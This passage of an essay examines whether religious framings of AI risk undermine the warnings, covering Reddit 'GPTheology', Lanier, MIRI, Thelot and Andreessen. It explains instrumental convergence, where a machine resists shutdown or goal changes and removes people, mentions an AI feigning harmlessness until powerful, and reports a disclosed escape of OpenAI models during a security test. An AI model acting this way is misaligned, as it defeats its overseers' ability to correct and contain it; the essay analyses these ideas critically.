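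The same uneasiness can appear without a spirit, in the Christian sense, living in the machine. Singler describes people who saw a dark god or a goddess of light in a language model's strange responses to certain words. One of them, Watkins, knew that one of these words might simply be the name of a cryptocurrency expert in the training data. He still took the responses as a sign of something transcendent and coined the term "LLM theism", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot.

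Secular warnings can also strengthen religious ones. For *AI Has a God Problem*, Higgins (2026) interviewed Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who had preached that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson said that in about 50 years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything, including war. He said that when people hear predictions of doom, they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. This is the reverse of the influence Geraci traced from religion to talk about technology.

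### Religious talk on Reddit

Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, looked for religious ideas among ordinary Reddit users, who are more typical of AI users than pastors and well-known investors are. The researchers use "GPTheology" to mean treating ChatGPT and similar systems as divine or as a channel for God or Satan.

The researchers searched six Reddit communities, five devoted to technology, the future or philosophy and one to Christianity, for phrases such as "AI god" and "pray to AI". They collected the top posts and up to ten comments on each, for a total of 2,051 texts. A small language model then extracted 7,857 religious or spiritual statements. A program repeatedly grouped the most similar statements under summaries written by the model, until it had 29 trees of related ideas. They labelled the main groups by hand.

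Scholars of religion found four broad themes in how users talked about AI. Some users described the Singularity as an end of the world, and one called it the "Rapture of the Nerds". Others hoped that AI would save them from death, and others treated their daily use of it like prayer. The fourth theme was conflict with established religion. For example, some Christians speculated that joining human brains to AI might produce the Antichrist. A few users had simulated conversations with dead relatives and found this comforting.

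Cheres and colleagues conclude that new belief systems are developing around AI, and that their religious framing "arose organically" from the discussions. The data cannot support the second claim, because the researchers searched for religious phrases and then asked a model to extract religious points. Some of their search terms, such as "I talk to ChatGPT every day" and "I ask AI for life advice", were not religious, but they counted them under prayer and ritual. Many of the posts were jokes, such as one by a user who is polite to AI in the hope that it will spare him in the revolution. The study shows that religious talk about AI takes many forms, but it does not measure what share of users talk this way or how many of them mean it.

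### How widely the pattern applies

Scholars acknowledge that the pattern is narrower than the word "religion" suggests. Singler told Farsight that futurists draw "predominantly" on Western European Protestantism and on a very simplified idea of God as all-knowing and all-powerful. The Immanent Frame traces the Singularity to an even more specific source, the Californian mixture of counterculture, spiritual experiment and engineering from which Silicon Valley grew. Syed Mustafa Ali argued at the time of the Bedford conference that Geraci's theory overlooks the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson published this criticism in their symposium and praised it.

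Some Muslims ask whether their religion permits the pursuit of AI, given its prohibition on making human-like things. Singler also mentions research by Geraci and a colleague on Hindus who connect AI with Kalki, the last incarnation of Vishnu, who comes to restore the world at the end of the present age. This eschatology is hopeful, and in it AI may help with the restoration.

Singler calls her position "methodologically agnostic", meaning that she does not judge whether any of these beliefs are true. She tries to understand both believers, who may find it ridiculous that engineers could build a god, and people who think humans invented all gods, who may see nothing new in it. Her research can help explain why Musk's listeners recognised a demon so easily, but she was not studying whether AI is dangerous.

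## Does a likeness to religion count against warnings about AI?

Singler leaves open whether AI is dangerous, but many critics treat the likeness to religion as a reason to take the warnings less seriously. Two of them argue this in enough detail to examine step by step. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, answered Musk within weeks of the MIT talk, and Ruby Thelot wrote more than a decade later, in 2026.

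### Lanier's deity and its priests

Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, was responding to Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, both of whom he said he respected. Edge, a website where scientists discuss each other's ideas, published the piece three weeks after the demon remark. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The programs that people call AI are not free-standing minds. They work because a great many people supply them with examples.
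2. The story of a coming superintelligence presents such programs as a new kind of being that will soon have supreme power. This gives them the part of a deity.
3. People who thought they were serving a deity have often really served its priests. In the same way, people whose data help "the AI" mostly enrich whoever owns the computers.
4. When a machine hurts people, the harm comes from the device that acts on the world, and it matters little what directs the device.
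5. So the fear of superintelligence is misplaced, and the story does more damage than the machines.

Lanier's main example is automatic translation. For decades researchers looked for a compact set of rules for translating between languages, and they failed. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by matching new documents against a huge collection of human translations. Because slang and current events change, companies had to collect new examples every day from millions of translators, without telling or paying them. Translators' incomes fell, although the service could not run without their work.

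This is a serious complaint, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because a technology that workers build for the benefit of an elite can still harm people.

Lanier's claim about devices matters more here. He asks readers to imagine cheap 3D-printed drones that kill people, sent out either by teenagers or terrorists or by an algorithm. He thinks it makes no real difference which, so society should work on controlling the drones. But he stipulates that the algorithm does "exactly the same thing" as the teenagers, which leaves out whatever intelligence might add, such as finding a way around the controls. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a similar objection. It compares Lanier's view to saying that humans rule the planet because of their bodies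 and not their intelligence, even though chimpanzees also have good hands.

### A demon without malice

MIRI mostly replied to other people in the Edge discussion. The psychologist Steven Pinker had asked why a very intelligent robot would want to depose its masters. In his view, the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, not intelligence, so there is no reason to expect it in a machine. This is a good objection to the idea that AI would be like a demon. MIRI agreed that intelligence doesn't give a machine any particular goal, but denied that the danger depends on an urge to dominate.

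Suppose a very capable machine has only one goal, to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers or a better design would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire computers and the materials to build them, and to improve itself. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or giving it another goal, because either would result in fewer digits. People use resources that it could turn into computers, and they might switch it off or build a rival, so it has a reason to get rid of them. Most of this reasoning would still hold for almost any other goal.

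This is the argument from instrumental convergence. It explains why a machine might harm people without assuming that it is malicious, as a demon would be, and a sceptic can dispute each step. For example, a machine may have a reason to do something and still not do it. The machine must also plan far ahead, be capable enough to succeed and pursue its goal without limit. A machine asked for only a thousand digits would finish at once and have little use for more resources. MIRI refers readers to Bostrom's book for replies to this sort of objection. Developers also train today's systems in ways that may produce a mix of tendencies rather than a single overriding goal. Researchers have to test these systems to find out how far the argument applies to them.

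AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, as saying that the concern is not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. A machine could choose extremely well by the standard its designers gave it, but that standard might differ from what people value. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources.

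He admitted that many arguments for AI risk were unconvincing, especially those in which a machine spontaneously becomes conscious and evil. But he thought a convincing argument that the chance of disaster was more than infinitesimal was enough reason to take the risk seriously. He also told the story of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a fair warning to confident sceptics, although experts have also been right to dismiss many ideas.

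### Musk's deadline

Musk took part in the Edge discussion too. His comment soon disappeared from the site, but *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a thread on LessWrong, reproduces it. Musk wrote that progress was close to exponential and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. One reader suspected an impostor because the ten-year limit seemed overconfident, but others found news reports that treated the comment as genuine.

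The five years ended in November 2019 and the ten in November 2024. AI did some harm in that time, but nothing happened that most people would recognise as what Musk meant. Someone in the thread suggested that the forecast would come true if AI eliminated a tenth of jobs, or helped chemists invent new drugs faster than governments could regulate them, but a forecast read that loosely could hardly fail. On the most natural reading, Musk expected a dangerous system to get out of control by 2024, and he was wrong.

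Another part of the comment was more accurate. Musk said the leading companies believed they could stop bad systems from escaping onto the internet, and added, "That remains to be seen." In July 2026, about 20 months after his deadline, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped. Those models were not superintelligent, but the companies had been overconfident in roughly the way he suspected.

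The missed deadline is a good reason to distrust Musk's dates, including his recent one for when humans will stop being in charge of the world, but a much weaker reason to distrust other people's warnings. Some of those people expect the crisis later than most experts do, which is unusual for a doomsday sect. MIRI cited a survey in which leading AI scientists gave a median 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and said that its own author and Bostrom put more weight on later years.

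### Thelot's six stages

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues from the shape of the story:

1. Most millenarian stories pass through the same six stages, from a corrupt world to a perfect one.
2. The story that people tell about AI passes through them too.
3. Wikipedia lists more than 200 occasions on which somebody publicly predicted the end of the world, and the world is still here.
4. The AI apocalypse is no different from the earlier ones, so the warnings should matter less to policy. They are more interesting as an expression of old anxieties.

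The table below gives Thelot's stages and Thelot's AI version of each. The last two columns, added here, show who tends to hold each claim about AI and how well the stages fit warnings of nuclear war.

| Stage | Thelot's AI version | Who tends to hold it | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | Optimists | Hostile states stockpile bombs |
| Prophecy | AI will free us from our bodies | Optimists | Scientists warn that the bombs could end civilisation |
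| Tribulation | People lose jobs and society is upended | Both | Arms races and crises |
| Existential risk | Misaligned superintelligence could end humanity | Pessimists, and some optimists | All-out war and nuclear winter |
| Intervention | A researcher solves the alignment problem | Both | Leaders agree to disarm |
| Utopia | Abundance and digital immortality | Optimists | A world at peace without the bomb |

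Few people believe everything in the AI column, which runs from Kurzweil's complaint about the body through Yudkowsky's catastrophe to Kurzweil's paradise. Some people, including Musk, do believe in both the danger and the paradise, but they usually see them as alternatives. Either humanity keeps control of AI and prospers, or it loses control and perhaps dies. In a millenarian story, the catastrophe leads to the paradise. Thelot says the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" in the pessimists' story too, but people who ask for a pause in AI development evidently think it is neither.

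The nuclear column fits about as well as the AI one. In 1946 several scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb contributed to a book of warnings called *One World or None*, and the title alone covers the last three stages. The bombs and the danger were real. Thelot illustrates the stages with an asteroid that scientists work out how to divert at the last moment. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and astronomers sensibly look out for them. If a pattern fits real dangers as well as imaginary ones, finding it in a warning is little evidence of whether the danger is real.

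The list of failed predictions is somewhat better evidence. It shows how readily people predict the end of the world on poor grounds, which is a reason to start out sceptical of anyone who predicts it, although the list could never include a correct prediction because nobody would survive to record it. Most of the predictions come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, according to Thelot, and many of those rested on scripture. Whether a warning about AI belongs with them depends on the reasons behind it. Thelot mentions instrumental convergence but confuses it with the idea that a machine might pretend to be harmless until it is powerful, and does not say what is wrong with either idea.

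### A charge that suits opposite sides

Lanier and Thelot both worry about the power of technology companies and their owners, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants companies to build AI as fast as they can, makes much the same argument about religion. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he says concern about AI risk has become a cult with "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". As evidence, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism with AI examples inserted in brackets.

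Some of Andreessen's insertions fit the definition poorly. It requires a new, purified world after the disaster, and he inserts "AI bans", which don't describe such a world. He comes closer to describing one in his own essay, where he promises every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love" and foresees cures for all diseases and travel between the stars. He also calls developing AI a moral obligation. If sounding religious were a reason for governments to ignore people, it would apply to Andreessen at least as much as to those he criticizes.

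The writer Alan Jacobs published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, in which he points out that accusing people of being in a cult does not answer whether AI will kill us all. Jacobs sees no plausible way that it could, so he is not defending his own side.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a cruder version of the charge, from a critic who accuses Bostrom and others of creating a new religion to "preserve the establishment". The survey treats such accusations more as attacks on character than as arguments. It is at least odd that this critic sees the supposed religion as protecting the elite, while Andreessen sees it as threatening to ruin the technology industry.

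Guests on the Lex Fridman podcast who were optimistic about existential risk from AI rarely likened warnings about it to religion. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026, first released in 2025) used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from episodes 1 to 493, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and executives. The arguments included 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic. The study sorted the optimists' reasoning into 38 lines of argument. One of these, that talk of doom resembles a new religion, was made only once, by one speaker. By comparison, ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

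The true figure is a little higher, because Andreessen also called the warnings "religious speculation" on the podcast, and the study counts that remark in a different category. Guests may also be politer in a three-hour interview than in essays. Still, the charge seems much less common among people who argue about AI at length than its fame suggests. Koçak and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk concerned forecasts or causal claims. Asking whether someone sounds religious can settle very few of these.

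### How much the likeness is worth

A religious origin does not make a belief false. Someone might fear AI only because they grew up reading the Book of Revelation, and AI might still be dangerous. The origin can still matter, because if people would have believed in the danger whether or not it was real, their belief is no evidence that it is. This undermines an appeal to how many people are worried, but not the argument about digits of pi, which anyone can check without knowing who thought of it.

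The style of a warning may also be weak evidence about its truth. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 warnings of catastrophe are true, and that 80% of the false warnings and 60% of the true ones have an apocalyptic style. That makes 720 false warnings and 60 true ones in this style. Someone who gave a warning a 10% chance of being true, and then noticed that it had this style, should lower the chance to 60 in 780, or about 7.7%.

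The result depends on the ratio between the two percentages. If only 8% of true warnings sounded apocalyptic, the chance would fall to about 1%, and Thelot's conclusion would look much stronger. But this seems unlikely, because it is hard to warn people of human extinction without sounding apocalyptic. A government that would act on a 10% chance of extinction would presumably also act on a 7.7% chance.

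The sociologist James Hughes took a middle position in "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He thought that millennial habits of thought could bias people's judgment of real dangers. Some people become too hopeful, some become fatalistic, and some believe that a small enlightened group will determine the outcome. People who know about these habits can correct for them without dismissing the danger.

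This seems about right, and it is more useful than calling the warnings religious because it shows people what to look for. Musk's ten-year limit may reflect the habit of expecting the end soon. His later view that superintelligence is inevitable, so one might as well join in, looks much like fatalism. Both are reasons to adjust particular claims Musk makes, but not to stop testing AI systems.

### Whether developers control their systems

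Andreessen also asked, more usefully, what testable hypothesis the people who warn about AI have and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but researchers can already test his own essay's description of AI as "controlled by people".

That description is hard to reconcile with the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, which happened during a security test. People had built and owned those models but for a time did not control them. A single incident can't show how often control fails, or how much harder a more capable system would be to stop.

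It also doesn't show that a superintelligence is coming or would be hostile. But it does count against Lanier's claim that AI is more dangerous as a "fake thing" than it would be as a real one. He denied that the algorithms amounted to a creature with a will of its own, not that they were real. But a program that gets out of a test and hacks a company is a problem whether or not anyone calls it a creature. Lanier also wrote that no algorithm was good enough to run his killer drones "for the time being", which was reasonable in 2014 but could only be a temporary reassurance.

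Several of his other points still hold. Language models depend on the writing of millions of people, most of whom have received nothing for it. Talk of what "the AI" wants or decides can help a company avoid responsibility for what it built. His advice to control dangerous devices is good even if he was wrong about intelligence, because a lock on a laboratory that handles deadly viruses is useful against terrorists as well as machines. But such controls can't be the only precaution, because a capable enough machine might persuade someone to open the door.
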